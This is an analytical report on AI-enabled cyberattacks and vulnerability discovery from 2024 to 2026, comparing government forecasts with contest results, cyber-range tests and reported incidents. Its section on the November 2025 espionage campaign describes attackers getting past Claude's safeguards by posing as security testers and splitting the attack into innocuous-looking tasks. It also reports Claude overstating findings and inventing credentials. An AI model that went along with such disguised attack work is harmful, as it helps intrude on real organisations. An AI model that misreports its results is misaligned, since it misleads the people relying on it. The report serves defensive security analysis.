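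DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and Carney's slides for the agency, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give combined totals for all teams.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
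| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

DARPA first said the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so older accounts give a success rate of 77%. The two rounds used different software and rules, and better language models came out between them, so the improvement isn't all due to the teams.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) draw on the finalists' code and the competition records to describe two methods that most teams combined. One was fuzzing, with language models supplying better starting inputs. In the other, models and conventional analysis tools picked out suspicious code, and an agent then tried to write an input that would trigger a flaw there. Some teams used one agent to work out how to reach the suspicious code and another to work out how to make it fail. When an attempt failed, a fuzzer could start from that input and sometimes trigger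 the flaw.

To see what the AI added, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws under ideal conditions. It found 34. The finalists' systems found 22 that the fuzzer could not, and the researchers credit language models with most of that advantage. Reaching some of these flaws required a valid file in a complicated format such as PDF. Random changes almost never produce such a file, but a model can read the code and write one. But for 15 of the 22, the task had already pointed the systems to a recent change in the code. The organisers had also supplied harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to the part of the software under test.

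The real flaws are better evidence on zero-days, because nobody had planted them. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. The software's maintainers found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched. The counts may differ because organisers had not yet confirmed some finds in August. DARPA then paid the finalists to search other important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 more vulnerabilities by the time the payments ended in March 2026.

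Carney's slides define DARPA's widely repeated figure of about $152 per task as the cost of each success of any kind, whether a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle linking several of these, so it is not the cost of finding a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models. That total works out at about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count. One system would probably need less, since all seven teams paid to search the same code and also to write patches. Either figure would be a small expense for an intelligence service, and many criminals could afford $5,000.

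The final, which lasted about 143 hours, also tested how long AI systems could work unattended, and they did worse at this. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Team Atlanta, which won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, built most of its lead after close rivals had stopped. Zhang and colleagues blame these failures more on engineering faults than on limits to what the AI could do. The failures only weakly support the NCSC's belief that people would have to stay involved, because engineers can fix such faults quickly once they know about them.

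Repairs lagged behind discovery, a problem only for defenders, since attackers do not need to fix the flaws they find. Zhang and colleagues gave two off-the-shelf AI agents proof of each flaw and asked for patches. Human reviewers rejected 20 of one agent's 53 patches and 26 of the other's 57, although all had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches only hid the crash, and others changed what the program did.

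But an attacker has to turn a flaw into a way of gaining access, which the contest did not require. A team only had to prove the flaw by making the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, automated systems did write exploits for use against each other, but on software built specially for that contest.

### Whether attackers needed their own models

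The NCSC had tied its zero-day forecast to attackers able to fine-tune models or build their own. In the contest, however, general models with good software around them were enough to find real zero-days. Carney's slides list each finalist's three most-used language models, all of them commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Zhang and colleagues, two teams fine-tuned open-source models, and only one of them used its fine-tuned model in the final.

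Each team in the contest received $50,000 of credit for commercial models, so it had little reason to try anything else. The results are therefore weak evidence of what open-weight models could have done. A government might still build its own system to keep its targets secret, but it would not need one to find flaws.

The other half of the British argument, about expertise, was better supported. The finalists included university research groups and established security companies, and Google and XBOW also employ specialists. DARPA published four of the seven systems on the day of the results and planned to release the rest, so later users could build on them. But the systems still needed large cloud computing clusters and considerable setup. In 2025 the evidence suggested that the capability was not limited to a few governments but still required skill.

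### What other agencies published in 2025

ENISA, Australia's signals-intelligence agency and the US intelligence community also issued major threat reports that year. None of these reports contains a clear counterpart to the British forecasts.

ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2025*, published in October, has a section called "Predictable use of AI". It describes attackers using AI for phishing, research and malware development, mostly to improve existing operations "rather than achieve breakthrough capabilities". ENISA was particularly concerned about "stand-alone malicious AI systems" that had appeared since the start of 2025, and named one, Xanthorox AI. "Stand-alone" means that criminals run the system on their own servers instead of tricking a commercial chatbot, not that it attacks by itself. The section does not assess AI-run intrusions or AI discovery of zero-days.

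The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–25*, released on 14 October, judged that AI "almost certainly" let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Its chapter on threats doesn't address AI-run intrusions or AI discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities. The closest it comes is a remark that AI can manage botnets, networks of hijacked devices, in attacks that flood a website with traffic, which knock a service offline without breaking into it. The directorate also described a Chinese state group, APT40, that often exploited flaws within hours or days of someone publishing a working demonstration, but it did not attribute that speed to AI.

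The U.S. Intelligence Community presented its annual threat assessment to the Senate on 25 March. Reuters' *China poses top military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* (2025) reported that the assessment named China as the leading cyber threat and said Beijing aimed to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. These judgements don't show whether American analysts expected AI to run intrusions or find zero-days.

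The European and Australian silence does not imply disagreement with Britain. Both reports mainly describe attacks from the preceding year, whereas the NCSC was forecasting the next two. They also appeared before Anthropic disclosed a campaign in November 2025 in which an AI agent achieved "autonomous intrusion in a small number of cases", according to CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*.

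## November 2025 to March 2026: a largely automated spying campaign and the French assessment

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a spying operation in which AI had done most of the hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It had noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

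### How people and AI divided the work

The operators built a software framework that split each attack into small technical jobs, gave these to several copies of Claude, stored the results and moved the operation from one stage to the next. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Claude's training should have made it refuse to take part, but the deception worked until the group's sustained activity led to its detection.

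| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Initial access | Looked for weak points, wrote and tested exploit code | Approved the move to an active attack |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the credentials, authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
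| Exfiltration | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
| Record-keeping | Documented the whole operation | Nothing |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. Anthropic's shorter summary mentions "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. The full report gives two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for roughly 3–5% of the working time in these examples. The overall estimate is harder to check because Anthropic inferred it from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, and did not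 publish the calculation.

If Anthropic's account is right, it contradicts one of the British forecasts. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give attackers of any kind minimal or no help with lateral movement over the next two years. Within that period, Claude was working out, without step-by-step direction, which stolen credentials opened which systems. Few attackers were using AI this way, however. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that only 54 had used its models for lateral movement.

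The May 2025 forecast was more accurate, since skilled people were still involved, as the NCSC had said they would need to be. But this group rented a commercial model, a case the NCSC's zero-day forecast had left out, and its other tools were mostly open-source penetration-testing programs.

Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Unchecked errors like these spread because each stage starts from the results of the one before. Anthropic called such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

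The human approvals therefore served to control the operation's risks and to catch Claude's errors. A reckless operator could stop controlling the risks at any time, but would still need people to catch errors unless models made fewer mistakes or software could catch them, as XBOW's validators already did for some flaws.

The campaign provides little evidence about AI discovery of zero-days. Anthropic wrote that Claude "autonomously discovered vulnerabilities" in the targets, but a vulnerability in one organisation's systems need not be a zero-day, and that term does not appear in the report.

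### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers questioned how much the AI had done. Anthropic had called the campaign the first documented large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, was more cautious in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He said the hardest part was building the framework, which people did. The 80–90% figure covers tactical work during the operation, so it presumably leaves out that preparation. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten without the AI.

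Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, welcomed the disclosure but wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. She added that they also did not know how often people had stepped in or how reliable the model's output had been. Anthropic's table of examples provides some of this information, but only for two selected stages.

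The speed of the operation does not settle Easterly's question. Anthropic treated it as proof that the AI was working autonomously, and at first reported thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, but conventional scanning software is at least as fast. Anthropic's description of Claude interpreting stolen data and choosing what to do next is better evidence of autonomy, because a scanner cannot do those things, but outsiders have to take that description on trust.

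Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders search their own networks for the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with. This would have helped the recipients but did not let anyone else check Anthropic's account.

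Some critics suspected a commercial motive. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Anthropic did have an interest in seeming both powerful and responsible, which is a good reason to want independent confirmation but not evidence that the campaign was invented. If Anthropic had invented it as a success story, it would probably have left out the made-up credentials.

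In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Independent tests from earlier in 2025 weaken his objection. The security company Forescout asked dozens of models to help find and exploit flaws, and was surprised that they rarely refused on ethical grounds. But these tests were small, and a sustained attack on real organisations should be harder to disguise.

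Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one. Saade suggested they may have wanted to be seen. Klein based the attribution on similarities to earlier Chinese groups and on the choice of targets. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work on a Chinese holiday. If the attribution is wrong, the case could be more worrying, because a group without a government's resources might have carried out the campaign.

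Guru and two colleagues at Anthropic later reported that the group had used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that the company rated a medium risk. They found that the group differed from those accounts mainly in how it used an agent to link the techniques into one operation. This fits Beaumont's point that the techniques were ordinary, but doesn't settle the agencies' dispute, which is about whether people or AI carry out the attack chain. An autonomous intrusion can rely entirely on old techniques.

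### What France concluded

ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, dated 4 February 2026, is a 12-page synthesis of the threat from generative AI during 2025. It covers both what the agency had observed and what AI could do, and some of its claims are better supported than others.

| ANSSI's statement | Type | Support given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It knew of no AI-aided attack on French targets | Observation | The agency's own knowledge |
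| It had not itself identified an AI system able to carry out every stage of an attack alone | Observation about a capability | The agency's own knowledge |
| There was no proven case of anyone exploiting a zero-day discovered by generative AI | Observation, not limited to France | Two web articles, from April and July 2025 |
| Most available systems were reportedly too unstable and limited to find zero-days quickly and in quantity | Capability | The July 2025 article |
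| The most mature attackers could plausibly automate an attack chain fully or almost fully in the short or medium term | Forecast | No source |

The first statement is hard to take literally. Further down the same page, ANSSI says its investigators had several times seen attackers use apparently AI-made websites to host malicious code or to profile visitors before attacking them. The agency also says that Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group, had reportedly used AI to write phishing material, and it cites Microsoft as saying the group had targeted France among other countries. Neither example proves that AI helped in a successful attack on a French organisation. ANSSI may have meant something narrower, such as an attack in which AI itself did the hacking, but it did not define the phrase.

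The word "itself" in the second statement translates *en propre*, and a summary could easily omit it. ANSSI reported what it had identified and did not claim that no such system existed.

The two governments did not necessarily disagree about how likely full automation was, although ANSSI's forecast sounds bolder than Britain's "unlikely" of May 2025. Britain's term meant a 25–35% chance, which can reasonably be called plausible. ANSSI also set no date for "short or medium term" and counted *almost* full automation, so the campaign Anthropic described might already meet its standard, whereas an attack with four human approvals would not have met Britain's.

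ANSSI's synthesis leaves out the campaign Anthropic reported, which was the most automated intrusion campaign then on record. Its 36 references include one item from the company, an October 2025 study of how attackers could corrupt a model's training data, but not the campaign report. ANSSI had time to include the report, since it cites other publications from 25 November and 18 December. It gives no reason for the omission. It may have doubted the evidence, or thought the case irrelevant because people had still made the main decisions.

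The French assessment cites the NCSC's 2025 assessment for its expectation that AI would improve the quality, number, variety and effectiveness of attacks, especially against poorly secured systems. It cites the NCSC's January 2024 assessment, whose two-year forecast had just run out, for its view that AI was harder to use in vulnerability research. ANSSI's caution about zero-days therefore repeats the older British view and is not independent evidence for it. The NCSC itself had revised that view by May 2025.

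### The tests behind the French view of zero-days

The July 2025 article was Forescout's *Artificial Exploits, Real Limitations*. The company gathered 56 models: 16 open-source ones, 23 that criminals advertised on underground forums and 17 commercial ones. It could not get proper access to 12 of the underground models, so its results cover 44. The testers played an opportunistic attacker with some technical knowledge. They gave each model two short pieces of code, about 350 lines long, and asked it to find the flaw. They then asked for working exploits for two small practice programs, and only models that solved the first went on to the second.

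| Task | Share of models that failed, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Find the first flaw | 48% |
| Find the second flaw | 55% |
| Exploit the easier program | 66% |
| Exploit the harder program | 93% |

ANSSI summarised this by saying that only three models had produced a working exploit, after many hours. That is true of the harder program, but 15 models succeeded on the easier one. The overall failure rates also understate what an attacker could do, because an attacker can use the best model available. The rates include 16 open-source models, many of them small or compressed versions, and none of these wrote a working exploit.

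In other ways, the test may have overstated the models' abilities. People guided them through the exploit tasks, corrected their commands and sometimes fixed the code by hand. Forescout also did not count false alarms, which can waste much of a vulnerability researcher's time.

The tests ran from February to April 2025, so the results were nine to twelve months old when ANSSI relied on them. They covered chatbots such as OpenAI's o3-mini and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a person passing information back and forth, but not agents that could run a program, see it fail and try again. Forescout had warned that tasks that were difficult in February had become easier by April, and that agents could reduce the work left to the user.

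ANSSI does not cite the results of DARPA's contest, which were better evidence and were available by February 2026. It does name Big Sleep and XBOW as signs of progress that might later help attackers, so it knew that defenders' tools were well ahead of those in Forescout's test.

Forescout repeated the exercise in 2026 with eight newer models, this time working as agents. All eight found both flaws. Four exploited the easier program without help, and two of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also exploited the harder one. Forescout had chosen strong models and left out the underground ones, so comparing overall success rates with those of 2025 would exaggerate the progress. Comparing successive models from the same developer is safer. Opus 4.6 exploited the harder program alone, which a 2025 Claude model had failed to do even with a person's help.

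Forescout then tested models on real software, OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of many Wi-Fi networks. Opus 4.6 found a serious flaw in three of five runs. In one of them the flaw was new, and Forescout's own researchers had missed it in an earlier review. With specialised tools built around Claude agents, Forescout found three more unknown flaws. Kimi K2.5, which had handled both practice programs, reported only false positives in all five runs, as did three other open-weight models. Success on the small exercises that ANSSI had relied on was therefore a poor predictor of finding zero-days in real software, and would have been even if the models had been current.

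The April 2025 article describes how someone used AI to write an exploit for a disclosed vulnerability before any public exploit existed. This is relevant to whether attackers can exploit a flaw before people install the update, but it can't show that nobody had exploited an AI-discovered zero-day. Forescout did address that question, writing in July 2025 that there was no clear evidence of real attackers using AI to reliably discover and exploit new flaws. ANSSI repeated much the same judgement seven months later without citing anything newer.

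### What the lack of observed cases could show

A lack of sightings means little if an agency would be unlikely to recognise a case. ANSSI admits that attackers' progress is hard to judge simply by watching how they interact with their targets.

ANSSI mostly sees the victim's side of an attack. In the Chinese campaign, a victim would have seen familiar tools, stolen credentials and a lot of activity in a short time. Anthropic recognised the AI's role because it could see the instructions to Claude and Claude's replies. Much of ANSSI's evidence of attackers' use of AI also comes from AI providers. For example, it cites Google's finding that at least 42 state-linked hacking operations had used Gemini in 2023 and 2024. A group running an open-weight model on its own machines would leave no record with an AI provider.

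ANSSI's *Cyber Threat Overview 2025*, published on 11 March 2026, explains that investigators recognised the AI-made websites because some paragraphs had unrelated text in the middle. Such detection can depend heavily on luck, since attackers who proofread their pages would not have left this clue.

The overview also reports that ANSSI confirmed 1,366 incidents in 2025 in which an attacker had succeeded. If AI had run 28 of these, or about 2%, and investigators had a one-in-ten chance of recognising each, they would have had a 5% chance of recognising none. If AI had run only five and investigators had an even chance of recognising each, the chance of missing them all would have been 3%. Nobody knows the real recognition rate. ANSSI's finding is therefore decent evidence that AI-run intrusions were not common in France, but weak evidence that there were none.

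Proving that AI discovered a zero-day is even harder. Investigators may recover an exploit and work out which flaw it uses, but this rarely tells them how the attacker found the flaw. The overview describes attackers using several zero-days in Ivanti network devices to break into French organisations, including government bodies. Evidence from the victims' machines could show that the attackers knew about those flaws, but probably not whether a person, a fuzzer or a language model had found them. Proof would usually have to come from an AI provider's records, a leak from the attackers or an arrest. One would therefore expect to hear of "no proven case" whether such discoveries had never happened or were rare and well hidden.

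The overview's short, cautious section on AI calls generative AI a "potential accelerator" of attackers' capabilities and says its use depends on their aims and, above all, their maturity. The section does not assess autonomous intrusion or AI-discovered zero-days, and refers readers to the February synthesis for more detail.

### The international report of February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments, came out in the same month as the French synthesis. Unlike ANSSI's synthesis, it takes account of the Anthropic case. It concludes, as quoted by TechInformed, that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". This is consistent with Anthropic's account, because people had approved the main steps. The conclusion covers reports from anyone in the world, while ANSSI's statement covers only the agency's own observations, but both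 are only as complete as the reporting.

The French assessment cited the limits of agents as well as the lack of known cases. It said that agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and that they still could not handle a job as complex as planning and booking a trip. An attack chain is also a long task, so this is a real reason to expect people to stay involved, and it fits the errors that Anthropic saw. But skill at one kind of long task is an imperfect guide to skill at another. Developers had trained models heavily on code, and an attacker can often test at once whether a password or an exploit works, whereas the faults in a travel plan may not show until the traveller leaves.

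Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find vulnerabilities and write exploits with less expertise. His point also applies to the French findings, because a group that needs one person for twenty minutes instead of a team can attack many more organisations, even if its attacks are not fully autonomous.

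The statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack was out of date within about five months. *BlueSTAR* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had carried out a breach of its production systems from start to finish. The agents were models under evaluation, not a spy agency's tools.

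## Spring 2026: what government tests of new models showed

ANSSI had to infer AI's role in attacks from the traces attackers left. Britain's AISI had better evidence because it ran the attacks itself on simulated systems. It had been testing frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the spring of 2026, two new models did much better than AISI's trend lines implied.

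### How AISI measures attack skill

In AISI's simpler tests, a model gets one self-contained problem, such as breaking into a flawed website or working out how a program operates without its source code. Many of these are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts them into four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert".

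To compare models over time, AISI also rates each task by how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model itself may be much faster or slower.

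The estimate depends heavily on the chosen success probability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* used 50% and put the best models of mid-2025 at over an hour. Under the constant failure rate that Ord first proposed, an hour at 50% corresponds to about 19 minutes at 80%, so the two figures agree fairly well.

AISI allows each attempt only 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The fixed limit makes old and new models comparable, but it understates what an attacker using more tokens could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve.

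The harder tests are the cyber ranges. In AISI's "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, the model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which requires reconnaissance, credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering across several machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up that gives a simple agent standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for single tasks. A second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

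Both ranges were easier than a real target. The model started with access to the network, so it skipped the initial break-in. The network had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI had also built a route to the goal into The Last Ones, whereas a real attacker can't be sure that one exists.

### The NCSC's warning of March 2026

In March 2026 the NCSC published *Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI*, an article written with AISI that reported AISI's tests of seven models. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an anonymous set of notes on the article, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. It completed an average of 15.6 of the 32 steps, at about £65 per attempt.

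AISI's April report confirms the average, which it rounds to 16 steps. It gives no cost, so the £65 figure comes only from the NCSC's article. A human expert would need about 14 hours to complete the whole range according to the article, and 20 according to AISI's report.

A £65 attempt typically got halfway through the range. No publicly available model had completed it at any price, and the best single run stopped at step 22. The average of 15.6 steps depended on giving the model extra processing time. Without it, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps, still roughly five times as many as the best model of 18 months earlier, which completed fewer than two.

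The NCSC concluded that money was replacing expertise as the main limit on attackers, because extra processing time improved the results without requiring more skill from the person running the model. This was a major change from 2024 and 2025, when it had stressed data and expertise as well as money. A lack of money alone would stop few attackers, since almost anyone can afford £65. But the test only partly supports the NCSC's conclusion, because AISI's specialists set up the agent and put it inside the network, which an unskilled attacker would have to do alone.

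The article also listed reasons why people still mattered. Models lost track during long operations, and the same model could do well in one run and badly in the next. They were weak at reverse engineering, cryptography and malware development. They also set off many alerts, so an organisation with good monitoring could detect them. The NCSC expected AI to speed up attacks on "soft" targets first. It warned that the models' weaknesses "aren't permanent barriers" and told defenders to assume that some attackers already had capable AI tools.

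The article's practical advice was mostly conventional: organisations should know which machines they own, control who can access them, configure them securely and keep logs. It also encouraged organisations to use AI themselves. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists the three uses the article covered as hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

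### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The NCSC's statement that no public model had completed the range was soon out of date. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, and gave it only to selected organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, without putting the model on sale.

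AISI tested Mythos Preview the same month. The model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges; before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. It completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones and was the first model to finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

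| Model | AISI's report | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three completions versus six would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before. The first version's failure there is little evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment, because that version got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary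 office computers.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI would not say whether the model could do the same to well-defended networks. The result did not settle whether Britain's 2025 forecast was right that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, because the automated attack began partway through the attack chain and the target was easy.

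### How fast the time horizon was growing

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In April, WiredGov's notice *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* gave a still shorter figure of four months.

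Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. To reach eight hours, a full working day, the horizon would have to grow thirtyfold, or double 4.9 times. If it doubled every eight months, that would take 39 months, until around the end of 2028. If it doubled every 4.7 months, that would take 23 months, until late August 2027.

By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview seems to have been able to reliably complete tasks that AISI rated at more than eight hours. AISI's set had six such tasks, and the model solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit.

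The projection is crude because it starts from a single model, which may have been above or below the trend. The 4.7-month estimate was fairly robust. Leaving out any one model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, implied 4.2 months for software tasks. How far the new models were above the trend is much less certain, because they completed almost all the tasks. The longest task was 12 hours, and few humans had been timed on the long ones. AISI said it could not tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

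Other tests point to a smaller jump. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, some people had seen little difference between the two models because they were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

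### What Mythos Preview found in real software

Those partners belonged to Project Glasswing, which gave organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic claimed that the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI's evaluation supported both claims to some extent, since the model discovered and exploited weaknesses without help. But these weaknesses were in test systems, so the evidence on zero-days had to come from the companies that make real software.

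The best-known result came from Mozilla, where Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, pointed out that nobody had disclosed how severe these were. An earlier test with a Claude Opus model had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity. If the same share applied to the 271, about 170 would be high-severity, though a more thorough search could easily turn up a larger share of minor ones.

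Mozilla said the model was as good as elite security researchers but had found no entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, also noted that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Epoch AI counted new high and critical vulnerabilities in the public record from 21 organisations in the project. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

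This left ANSSI's February doubts that AI could find many zero-days quickly badly out of date. ANSSI had also found no proven attack that used an AI-discovered zero-day, and that finding still stood because the Glasswing partners were defenders.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview itself caused the surge. Glasswing also suddenly increased spending on finding flaws, and Epoch AI thought earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already picked out the relevant code, so this weakens Anthropic's claim only if the small models had to search as widely as Mythos Preview did.

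The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, were less impressed than Mozilla. Mythos Preview gave them one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding issues than earlier tools. Several AI scanners had already checked curl's code, so there may have been little left for any model to find. Overall, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That saves a lot of time for experts, who have to check each report.

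The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long trial in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's published source code, with help from AISI and the NCSC. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in token costs, or about £32 each. The owners already knew about some of the flaws and had contained them, but others were new. One would have let an outsider run code in the automated build system behind a key government digital service. The teams found no sign that attackers had exploited any of the flaws, and the owners fixed all the critical ones.

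The organisers reported that many frontier and near-frontier models did about equally well at this work if people divided the task sensibly. That fits Epoch AI's suspicion that the choice of model mattered less for finding flaws than for exploiting them. People also checked the important findings by hand, and the models produced candidates much faster than anyone could validate them. The £32 figure excludes the cost of this human labour.

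### The American evaluation

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 23 July the two bodies published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with others on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit.

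ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards points for each degree of control the model gains. The model gets a description of the flaw, as GPT-4 did in the Illinois experiment of 2024, so the results help indicate how quickly attackers could exploit known vulnerabilities. The benchmark does not test whether a model can discover a zero-day or get through a network.

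### Harder tests later in the year

After Mythos Preview, AISI needed ranges that the best models could still fail. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and AISI planted no route through it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results that AISI published on 1 December:

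| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence of reliability. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

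The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. In March, the NCSC had thought that models would struggle without people, partly because they were weak at specialist technical work. By December that reason applied much less, at least to the two best models.

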